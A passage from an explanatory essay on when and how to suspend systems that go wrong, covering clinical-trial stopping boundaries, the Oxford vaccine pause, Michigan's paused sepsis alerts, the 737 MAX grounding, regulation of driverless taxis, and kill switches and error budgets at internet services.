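A monitoring committee usually looks at the data several times. Researchers call a difference between two treatments statistically significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a drug is useless and the committee tests only once, at the end, it therefore has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a difference. If it tests at the same level after every batch of patients and stops the first time it finds significance, the chance of error is higher because each test can produce a false positive.

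| Number of equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one false alarm, with data accumulating | The same, if every look used only new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |

The middle column rises more slowly because each look includes the patients from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree. The last column is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for *n* looks, and it applies to an agency that tests each week's reversed decisions separately.

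The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. Statisticians call the required levels a *stopping boundary*. They express the evidence as a *z* value, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. A single test at the 5% level requires a *z* of 1.96. For five looks, the two best-known boundaries are those of Stuart Pocock, from 1977, and of Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, from 1979:

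| Look | Share of data collected | Pocock: *z* (significance level) | O'Brien-Fleming: *z* (significance level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.0013) |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.0084) |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) |

Pocock's boundary has the same height at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's is extremely high at the first look and falls almost to the ordinary level by the last. The reason lies in what they held constant. Add up the differences between the two groups over all batches so far. In a trial of a useless drug, chance makes this running total wander, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of batches. So at look *k* the *z* value equals the running total, in suitable units, divided by √k. O'Brien and Fleming require the total itself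 to reach the same height at every look, which gives

z = 2.04 × √(5/k).

The total after one batch must therefore be as large as the total required after all five, so the average difference per patient has to be five times as large at the first look as at the last. Under Pocock's boundary, it has to be only about 2.2 times as large.

If a drug works well enough to give a trial an 85% chance of success with a single test at the end, a committee using Pocock's boundary has about one chance in seven of stopping at the first look. With O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, the chance is below one in a thousand. But Pocock's boundary sets a stricter test at the end of the trial, so a final result significant at 0.03 fails under it and succeeds under O'Brien and Fleming's. To keep the same chance of detecting a real effect as a trial with one test, a sponsor using Pocock's boundary must also plan for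 about a fifth more patients, compared with about 3% more under O'Brien and Fleming's.

### Stopping for harm and stopping for benefit

A very high early boundary suits a stop for benefit. Ending a trial early because the drug seems to work cuts off evidence on side effects and long-term results, and doctors may then prescribe the drug to far more people than were in the trial. Early results are unstable, and a trial that stops at a high point tends to overestimate the benefit.

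Stopping for harm is different because the people at risk are in the trial now. Suppose that by the second look 18 participants have died, 14 of them on the drug and 4 on placebo, in groups of equal size. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a split at least that bad for the drug group would occur about 1.5% of the time. Counting equally lopsided splits in the other direction doubles the figure to 3%, far above the 0.13% that O'Brien and Fleming's boundary requires at that point. Few committees would want to wait for the boundary before recommending at least a pause. If 14 of the deaths were on placebo instead, carrying on would be easier to defend, because the result will guide treatment for years and the committee would need to be sure of the benefit. Many protocols therefore require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. This causes more false alarms, so some useful drugs will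 be delayed or abandoned.

A trial may also be stopped for *futility*, when the interim results make it very unlikely that the trial will show any benefit. The FDA lists futility, along with highly favourable and unfavourable results, among the findings that might ethically require ending a trial early. Participants in a futile trial are accepting burdens and risks for an answer that is already fairly clear.

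### One ill volunteer stops a vaccine trial

A boundary of this kind cannot be applied to a single event. In September 2020, one volunteer's unexplained illness in Britain was enough to pause trials of the COVID-19 vaccine that the University of Oxford and the drug company AstraZeneca were developing. DCAT VCI's *AstraZeneca Resumes Clinical Trials in the UK of COVID Vaccine* (2020) quotes the company's statement that, after a routine review on 6 September, the organisers chose to stop giving the vaccine in every country where they were testing it, so that independent committees and regulators could examine the safety data.

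Such a loose trigger will often produce a false alarm, because watching for many illnesses creates the same problem as checking the data many times. As an invented example, suppose that an illness strikes one person in 100,000 each year and that researchers follow 10,000 vaccinated people for three months. The expected number of cases is then 0.025. But a safety reviewer would be alarmed by any of perhaps 40 illnesses that rare, which together would produce one expected case. A single case of any of them would look like strong evidence against the vaccine, yet the chance of seeing at least one is about 63% even if the vaccine is harmless.

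Pausing was still reasonable. The volunteers were healthy when they joined, so a harmful vaccine would have made well people ill, and every day of vaccination would have exposed more of them. The organisers also stopped only vaccination, the part of the trial that created new risk. According to the University of Oxford's *Global clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine resume* (2020), all routine follow-up appointments continued, so the researchers kept gathering the evidence they needed to decide whether to restart.

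The pause lasted much longer in some countries than in others. The British committee finished its investigation and advised the national regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, that the trials could safely resume. AstraZeneca announced this on 12 September, six days after the pause began. *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine is back on track after getting the green light* (Baker, 2020) reported the next day that vaccination had restarted. Brazil, South Africa and Japan followed. The FDA authorised a restart only on 23 October, after 47 days. By then the trials had recruited more than 20,000 people worldwide, and AstraZeneca was waiting to test the vaccine on another 30,000 in the United States.

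The organisers could pause the trial on their own, but they needed regulators' agreement in each country to resume it. This division of authority works well with a loose trigger, because it makes stopping easy without letting those with an interest in the product decide that the danger has passed. It can also be slow. Even in a pandemic, the FDA took 41 days longer than the British regulator to agree. Andrew Pollard, who led the Oxford trial, welcomed the FDA's reaching "the same conclusion" as the other regulators. The extra time may have allowed a more thorough review, but outsiders had little evidence to judge by because, as Baker reported, Oxford declined to disclose details of the volunteer's illness.

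### Michigan pauses its sepsis alerts

Hospitals use software that decides, for each patient, whether to call a nurse or doctor. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the electronic health records company Epic Systems. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan explains in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an article from the university's hospital system, that the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. The score represents the patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. On Michigan's wards, a score of 6 triggered an alert.

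Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The hospital's committee on clinical AI, which Singh led, made the decision after nurses reported that the number of alerts had risen to a level that "felt untenable", in Singh's words. None of the published accounts mentions a number of alerts, or a fall in accuracy, at which the committee had to act. The hospital used a score of 6 as the threshold for an alert about one patient, but it seems to have had no corresponding threshold for pausing the model.

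Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the nurses' impression matched the data. Singh was one of the authors. They calculated how many alerts the model would generate at a threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day, in four hospital systems including Michigan's. They lined up the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case:

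| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, which rose by 43% between the first row and the fifth, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The rise was visible before Michigan's pause. For eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert had stayed between 9% and 10%. If the hospitals had agreed to convene a review when that share reached 14%, the figures for the second week after the first case would have triggered one. A limit of 1,200 alerts a day would have triggered it a week later. These figures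 are for 24 hospitals combined, though. A single hospital would need a much lower limit on daily alerts, and in one with only a few dozen patients, the share with an alert would reach 14% by chance much more often.

It is less clear what the rise meant. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that Singh also co-wrote, calls the alerts spurious and attributes them to *dataset shift*. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* defines dataset shift as a difference in the joint distribution of a model's inputs and the outcomes it predicts between the data used to develop the model and the data it receives in use. Before the pandemic, a fever in a hospital patient was a fairly good sign of bacterial infection, but in April 2020 it was often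 a sign of COVID-19, so the same input no longer predicted the same outcome.

Wong and colleagues are more cautious. They did not measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which left sicker patients on the wards. By their figures, the loss of those patients alone could have raised the alert rate to at most 14%, which assumes that none of them would have had an alert and spreads the original 953 alerts over the remaining 6,634 patients. The further increase to 21% must come from sicker patients, a less accurate model, or both, and a count of alerts can't separate these causes.

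The pause can be justified without settling the matter. An alert helps only if somebody has time to respond, and nurses who get too many may start to dismiss them, as Citigroup's traders did with their warning boxes. False alerts are common even when a sepsis model is working normally. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found six false alerts for every true one at its chosen threshold. Switching the alerts off probably did little harm, because clinicians presumably fell back on their own judgement and, according to Wong and colleagues, nobody had reliably shown that sepsis warning systems improved patients' outcomes. However, the study does not report how patients fared during the pause, so we can only guess at the harm.

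### Earlier warnings than a nurse's complaint

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals have both clinicians and a governing committee watch for such problems. Clinicians report predictions that conflict with their own judgement, and the committee acknowledges each report and tells them what it has done. The committee also monitors the model's accuracy and asks about planned changes elsewhere in the hospital, because clinicians may be unable to see the cause of a problem. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly deteriorated when the hospital switched to data software that recorded identical measurements slightly differently. For sudden events such as a new disease, the letter lists temporary deactivation and retraining as possible responses, but it gives no level of error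 that would trigger either.

More recent guidance has made monitoring a standard expectation. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance encouraging makers of medical devices with AI functions to plan for monitoring after sale. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI asked hospitals to keep checking the quality of their AI tools and to report safety problems. Both documents are advisory. A hospital that follows them will collect better evidence, but it may still have no threshold at which it must switch a model off.

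Researchers are also trying to detect problems sooner. Establishing whether a patient had sepsis can take days, but the model's inputs are available at once, so a change in them might give an early warning. However, many changes in a hospital's data do not harm the predictions, and a hospital that stopped its model for every one would have constant false alarms. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on harmful shifts. A change in the inputs seems a better reason to start a review than to switch a model off.

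A paused model is easier to restart if it has kept calculating scores without showing them to clinicians. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model this way when it is new to a hospital, while staff compare its scores with what happens to the patients. The same method would work after a pause. Michigan appears to have been able to do this, since the scores that Wong and colleagues analysed run to 25 April 2020, after the alerts had stopped. Stopping only the alerts to nurses ended the interruptions and left the hospital with data for deciding when, or whether, to restart the alerts.

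## Aircraft and driverless taxis: stopping one vehicle or grounding the fleet

A hospital can switch off a model's alerts and carry on treating patients much as before, but a vehicle may be in the air or in the middle of a junction when something goes wrong. Whoever is in control has seconds to react. Regulators who want to stop every vehicle of that type must usually decide before the cause is known.

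### A switch that crews had seconds to use

The Boeing 737 MAX entered passenger service in May 2017 with automatic control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS relied on a single sensor. If that sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, MCAS tilted the tailplane to push the nose down, and a false reading could make it do so repeatedly. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX with a faulty sensor crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board.

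Pilots could disable MCAS on their own aircraft, without grounding the fleet, by using two cockpit switches that cut power to the motor that moved the tailplane. But they had to recognise the problem first, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, assumed in its guidance that they would react within four seconds. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and called the result "catastrophic". The staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test.

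Airline pilots were in a worse position than the test pilot because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. Even using the switches in time might not be enough. According to Ethiopian investigators, the crew in the second crash used them to cut the power but then could not move the tailplane by hand. The crew appear to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### A forecast of fifteen crashes

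Eight days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency *airworthiness directive*, a binding order about a type of aircraft, to remind pilots how to deal with a runaway tailplane. The agency had already decided that the permanent solution was to redesign MCAS, so under the directive the pilots' switches were the main safeguard until Boeing had new software.

FAA staff did not estimate the danger until December, so their estimate cannot have prompted the directive. They used the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which predicts how many accidents a defect will cause if the fleet keeps flying. They assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS misfired. They predicted that, even with the directive in force, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's life of about 30 years unless Boeing fixed the software.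 They presented this to a review board in Seattle on 11 December. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on it.

Officials later defended the decision. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that pilots were "part of the system" and that the agency relied on them to intervene. Steve Dickson, who took over the agency in 2019, testified that it had not known the root cause of the crash, but his later written answers acknowledged that the FAA knew a faulty sensor had set off MCAS.

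A rough calculation, which is not the FAA's, shows how waiting could seem tolerable on the agency's own figures. The forecast covered 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would amount to one in every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. The fleet was still small, and between the board's meeting and July 2019 it would have flown for about 240 aircraft-years, if deliveries had continued at the same pace. The expected number of crashes before the fix was therefore about 0.025, or one chance in 40. But that number depends on the assumption about pilots:

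| Share of pilots who fail to react properly | Expected crashes before July 2019 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 0.025 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.6 |

The FAA had little basis for the first row. If Boeing had passed on the simulator result, the staff would have had a reason to calculate the other rows too. Even a 1 in 40 chance of losing a full airliner was arguably too high, because airlines could have used other aircraft.

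### Three days in March 2019

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. By the FAA's estimate, the chance of a second such crash within four and a half months of the first was about one in 80. If the two crashes were related, that estimate was probably much too low.

China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March, before anyone had established a cause. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA said its review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no foreign regulator had supplied data to justify doing so. The Chinese and European regulators stopped flights until they had reason to think the aircraft safe, while the FAA wanted evidence of a common defect before it would stop them.

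The FAA got that evidence on the morning of 13 March. Boeing showed officials the two flight paths superimposed, and the paths looked alike. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were retracted, and MCAS works only when they are. Bahrami told the acting administrator that the FAA needed to ground the fleet. The order came at 3 p.m. Of the 387 aircraft worldwide, it covered the 74 belonging to U.S. airlines and any others in U.S. territory.

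None of this established a cause. The FAA did not yet have the data from the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorder, and the final report on the Lion Air crash was seven months away. The FAA acted because the two flights resembled each other, and it could have made such a resemblance a trigger in advance. For example, it could have decided in December to ground the fleet if another of the aircraft crashed soon after take-off, unless early evidence pointed to some other cause.

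Such a rule would have brought the grounding order forward by at most three days. The 387 aircraft flew about three aircraft-years in that time, compared with more than 100 between the two crashes. People died because of an earlier decision, in late 2018, to rely on pilots while Boeing redesigned the software. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft with the same fault in that period.

### Getting the aircraft back into the air

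In November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the new software might take about six weeks. The US grounding lasted 20 months, partly because engineers and regulators kept finding other problems. During tests in January 2020, an aircraft's flight control computers failed to start properly. Electrical wires ran too close together in about 12 places, and the FAA refused Boeing's request to leave them there. Boeing also found rags, tools and other debris in about half of the roughly 400 undelivered aircraft it inspected.

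The restart conditions therefore grew to cover faults that had not contributed to either crash. It would have been odd to ignore a wiring defect that could make a pilot lose control of the aircraft just because it hadn't prompted the grounding. But when the conditions can grow like this, nobody can say at the start how long a suspension will last.

The FAA proposed the main conditions for returning the 737 MAX to service in August 2020 and made them final that November. Boeing's new software compares two sensors and lets MCAS act only once for each high-nose reading. Airlines also had to separate the wires, revise the flight manual, test the sensors and make a flight without passengers. Pilots had to train in a simulator, and the FAA reviewed each American airline's training programme. In January 2019, Boeing had proposed training pilots on the revised MCAS with only written material.

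The new airworthiness directive required airlines to modify each aircraft "before further flight". This replaced the suspension of the whole type with a hold on each aircraft until it met the conditions, so airlines that worked quickly did not have to wait for the others. Other regulators made their own decisions. Europe's cleared the aircraft in January 2021, while Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023.

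DeFazio and Larsen (2020), the two congressmen who had led the House inquiry, wrote to the FAA in October 2020 to demand that it publish the design changes, the revised emergency procedures and the data behind any decision to let the aircraft fly again. They had good reason to ask, since the FAA had certified MCAS and, even after the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review had found that it complied with the rules.

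### When a stopped car is the hazard

When a driverless taxi's software cannot handle a situation, the car pulls over, stops where it is, or sends a question to a *remote assistant*, a person elsewhere who views the car's camera feeds and answers. This case-level hold usually causes little disruption, since the passenger waits while the fleet's other cars keep driving.

Stopping a single car causes problems when it stops in a traffic lane. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state to reject an application by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, to operate commercially throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about driverless cars that had blocked lanes for minutes to hours, often at junctions or on streets with buses. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026),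 a background paper for a hearing, recounts this history. Also in 2023, activists discovered that they could immobilise a car by putting a traffic cone on its hood, which in effect gave any passer-by the power to stop one.

Remote assistants can also mistakenly release a car that has stopped correctly. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

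### Cruise: the stop that did the harm

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission approved the expansion of Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, to round-the-clock commercial service in San Francisco. Within days, Cruise's cars froze at junctions and blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could suspend or revoke the company's permits but could not impose anything milder. It did not want to take all the cars off the road, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

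On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, then fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software was designed to pull over after some collisions, which is sensible after a minor one because a stopped car is a hazard to others. But the software did not recognise that she was under the car, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet, seriously injuring her.

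The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It accused the company of misrepresenting the crash by pausing the video before the dragging when showing it to officials. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The dispute matters because a regulator without its own cameras depends on the company's evidence. The footage up to the first stop suggested that the car had reacted reasonably to someone else's crime, but the dragging pointed to a flaw that every Cruise car might share. A regulator has good reason to suspend a company's permit solely for withholding evidence that would justify a suspension.

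Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human on board, and General Motors later stopped funding the taxi service. The DMV had earlier withdrawn the driverless permit of another company, Pony.ai, after a test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. A software error involving rounded numbers caused the crash, and the federal recall covered only three cars. But by late 2022 Pony.ai was allowed to test again with a safety driver in the car.

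Halving Cruise's fleet did not prevent the October crash. The remaining cars ran the same software, so the reduction could at best have halved the number of situations in which the fault might appear. One crash does not show that the reduction was useless, but limiting the fleet's size is a poor remedy for a fault that may injure someone the next time it occurs.

### California's intermediate sanctions

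California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that give the DMV formal powers short of suspension. The DMV may reduce the number of cars, restrict where and in what conditions they drive, limit their hours or require a person on board. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also lists speed limits among the possible restrictions. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has corrected the deficiencies. The separate permits that driverless taxi companies need from the Public Utilities Commission are unchanged, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

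The rules also give the DMV more evidence by requiring companies to report every case in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to move or retrieve it. The DMV had previously learned of such cases from social media and the news. It may also act against a company that fails to answer a request for information, a power that would have been useful in the Cruise case.

The California State Assembly lists no number of crashes or stops at which the DMV must impose a restriction. It also criticises the new "notice of noncompliance" that police can issue when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV, normally within 72 hours, but the police need not send a copy. The rules set no penalty, whereas a human driver who collects enough tickets eventually loses their licence.

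### The power failure: many holds at once

During a power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, stops by individual driverless taxis added up to a citywide problem. With the traffic lights out, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company clear the streets.

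Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but that they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm, and that these requests had piled up. Suppose a company has 20 assistants, who each need one minute per request. If ten cars ask for help at random moments in an hour, hardly any of them wait. If 600 cars ask at once because the lights have gone out, the last one waits half an hour, probably at a junction. A company that plans only for separate failures will have far too few assistants when one failure affects many cars at once.

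Limiting fleet size would help, because the delay depends on how many cars need help at once. With 300 cars, the longest wait in the example falls to 15 minutes, and fewer cars block the road during the wait. Restricting the area where cars operate could do more, if it took effect quickly. Under a 2024 state law, emergency officials can send companies a message directing their cars to avoid an area. This keeps more cars from entering, but cars already there still have to get out.

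Waymo has updated its software to handle dead traffic lights better. According to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*, the emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. Companies must now keep a dedicated line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. This requirement solves the problem of the 53-minute hold only if the person who answers can get the car moved.

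### School buses: a recall that left the cars running

Schools in Atlanta had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing school buses since May 2025, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. A software release that August made the problem worse. The cars already had a feature to stop them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus might conclude that it was in the way and drive on while children were still getting on or off. Waymo's own chronology, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), supplies most of these dates:

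| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo installs the release on most of its cars |
| 22 September | A car drives past a bus in the first known case caused by the release |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation, prompted by media reports |
| 30 October | Waymo's safety committee approves an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |

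The recall came after the repair and took no cars off the road. The main difference from an airworthiness directive that applies before further flight is that recalled vehicles can generally stay in use until the manufacturer makes the required fix. Waymo's cars drove with the fault for eight weeks after the first known case. By October, Waymo's engineers knew what was wrong and might have rolled the cars back to the version before August, which did not behave this way. Waymo's chronology does not mention that option. A rollback could have brought back older faults, as Knight Capital's did, so waiting for a tested fix was defensible if the cars avoided school buses until then.

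Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Blad reported that the district was still asking two months later. If the restriction had covered two hours each morning and two each afternoon on school days, it would have applied for 20 of the week's 168 hours. Perez found that when nobody stopped an AI system that was causing physical harm, it was mostly because they lacked the technical capacity. In Austin, by contrast, Waymo plainly had the means to keep its cars parked, but the district could not require it to.

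The best argument against a restriction is that the alternative might be no safer. Human drivers also pass school buses, as five other vehicles did in the incident of 12 January. Waymo claimed that after the update its cars did better than people around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If that is true, moving every Waymo passenger to a car with a human driver could increase the number of violations. But the Waymo car in the 12 January incident was empty, and parking an empty car does not put another human driver on the road.

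The update seems to have reduced the violations without ending them. Austin's school district recorded 19 in roughly the first three months of the school year. By late January the total was 23, an increase of four in about two months that included the Christmas holidays. Axios reports that five of the incidents took place in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, although the company did not finish installing the fix until 17 November. The fix could not have prevented the violation on 12 January, which followed a remote assistant's wrong answer.

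In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* cites as a reason that most of the incidents identified in the agency's first investigation occurred after the fix. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period after the fix was probably much longer than the eight weeks before it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That isn't conclusive either, since schools were closed for part of that time and not every violation leads to a citation. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how often Waymo's cars met stopped school buses, and how often they drove past them, both before and after it.

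## Internet services: disabling a rule, a feature or an integration

Engineers who run large internet services change them many times a day, and a mistake can reach users worldwide within seconds. They expect some changes to fail, so they prepare a way to withdraw a change before they release it. Suspension is part of their ordinary work, whereas for an aviation regulator it is a rare and disputed decision. Three large incidents in 2025 show where the engineers' preparation fell short.

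### Making a change easy to withdraw

In a *staged rollout*, engineers give a new version to a few users first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, tries new software on its own employees' traffic, then on growing percentages of customers, starting with those on free plans. *Code Orange* (2025) explains that each team must define beforehand which measurements count as failure. If a stage fails, the system automatically restores the previous version. Some teams set a low tolerance for errors and accept more false alarms, which is sensible because a false alarm only delays a release.

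A *feature flag* is a setting that turns part of a program on or off without anyone installing a new version. Engineers can use a flag to withdraw one feature and keep the rest of a release, whereas a rollback removes the whole release. A flag can also serve as a kill switch if it takes effect everywhere at once.

These controls can also cause failures. Knight Capital's disaster began with a reused flag. On 19 May 2025, a configuration change at Google mistakenly turned off a flag in the service that rents out virtual computers. According to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025), customers had trouble creating virtual computers in two American regions, among other problems, for 8 hours and 42 minutes.

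### An allowance for failure

Google's engineers also have a trigger for suspending changes altogether. They set a *service level objective* (SLO), a target such as "99.9% of requests succeed". The remaining 0.1% is the *error budget*, the amount of failure the service may have before the team must react. A 30-day month has 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% target allows

43,200 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

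of complete failure. If only a tenth of requests fail, the same budget lasts ten times as long.

Google's *How to alert on SLOs* advises against waiting until the budget is gone before alerting anyone. Engineers therefore watch the *burn rate*, which is the actual error rate divided by the rate the target allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly the month. Suppose a team wants an alert when the service uses 2% of its monthly budget in one hour. The month has 720 hours, so the threshold is

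0.02 × 720 = 14.4.

Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* gives the same figure, along with a second alert for slower failures:

| Budget used | Period | Burn rate | Share of requests failing | Time until the budget is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | 50 hours |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | 5 days |

A complete outage uses 2% of the budget in 52 seconds, so the first alert fires almost at once. If 1% of requests fail, the first alert never fires, but the second fires after 3.6 hours. Each alert also checks a window one-twelfth as long, for example five minutes as well as an hour, so it ends soon after the service recovers, even if the hourly average is still high.

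*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), published by Google, sets out model rules for an imaginary game service. If the service has overspent its error budget in the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases except security fixes and repairs for problems of the highest priority. The service keeps running. The team halts changes because they cause roughly 70% of outages.

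During the freeze, the policy requires the team to work on reliability if its own code or procedures used up the budget. If a company-wide network failure used it up, the team may keep developing features but still can't release them. Disputes go to the chief technology officer. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget (about eight minutes of complete failure at a 99.9% target) requires a written investigation with at least one urgent repair. The policy also has a review date, which Citigroup's loosened price threshold lacked.

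Releases resume once the service is back within its target over the preceding four weeks. This is easy to check but can take weeks to achieve. A one-hour outage puts a service with a 99.9% target over its error budget, and those errors count for four weeks even if the team repairs the fault the next day. Google Cloud (2018) calls the freeze a drastic last resort and suggests alternatives, such as agreeing to devote more of each work period to reliability.

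An error budget has two weaknesses as a trigger for systems that make decisions about people. First, like the system-wide trigger in the first section's example, it can miss a rule that fails a small group every time. A rule that fails for one user in 2,000 uses only half the budget. Second, a budget for failed requests does not count a request that succeeds but returns a wrong decision, so a benefits agency would need to count wrong decisions instead.

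### Google Cloud: an off control that took 40 minutes

On 12 June 2025, a fault in a system called Service Control disrupted Google's cloud services around the world. The system checks whether each request from a customer's software has permission and is within the customer's usage limits. Google's report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the fault to a feature added on 29 May to make extra checks on those limits.

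Google had rolled the feature out region by region. But the faulty code ran only when it processed a certain kind of policy data, and no such data existed during the rollout, so the rollout never tested that code. The feature also wasn't behind a feature flag. According to Google, a flag would have exposed the fault in testing, before it affected customers.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone inserted policy data with blank fields. Google had released Service Control's new code in stages, but the data that activated it spread to every region within seconds. The code could not handle the blank fields, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

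The feature did have a "red button", a kill switch for that part of the code. Staff were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The button was ready to deploy about 25 minutes after the incident began, and had reached all regions within 40. Diagnosis therefore took at most a quarter of the time, and preparing and distributing the stop took most of the rest. An organisation that relies on a kill switch should know how long it takes to work, and can find out only by using it in a drill.

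Most regions began to recover once the button was in place, starting with the smaller ones. In us-central1 in Iowa, one of the largest, the restart caused a new overload because the many copies of Service Control started at the same time and all read from the same database. Google had not programmed them to use *randomised exponential backoff*, in which each program waits a random time before trying again and waits longer after each failure.

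The waiting helps because it spreads out the requests. Suppose 10,000 programs each need one answer from a database that can give 500 answers a second. If all ask at once, the last waits 20 seconds, and any program that times out sooner and asks again makes the queue longer. If each first waits a random time of up to a minute, the database receives about 167 requests a second and can easily keep up. Google's engineers had to reduce the load manually by limiting how fast the programs started and moving some of the load to other databases. Full recovery in that region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

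The outage also delayed Google's first notice by about an hour, because its status page depended on the failed system. Some customers' own monitoring failed because it ran on Google Cloud. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption at GitLab, which hosts software projects. If every request had failed for that long, GitLab would have used up about four months of the downtime allowed by a 99.9% availability target.

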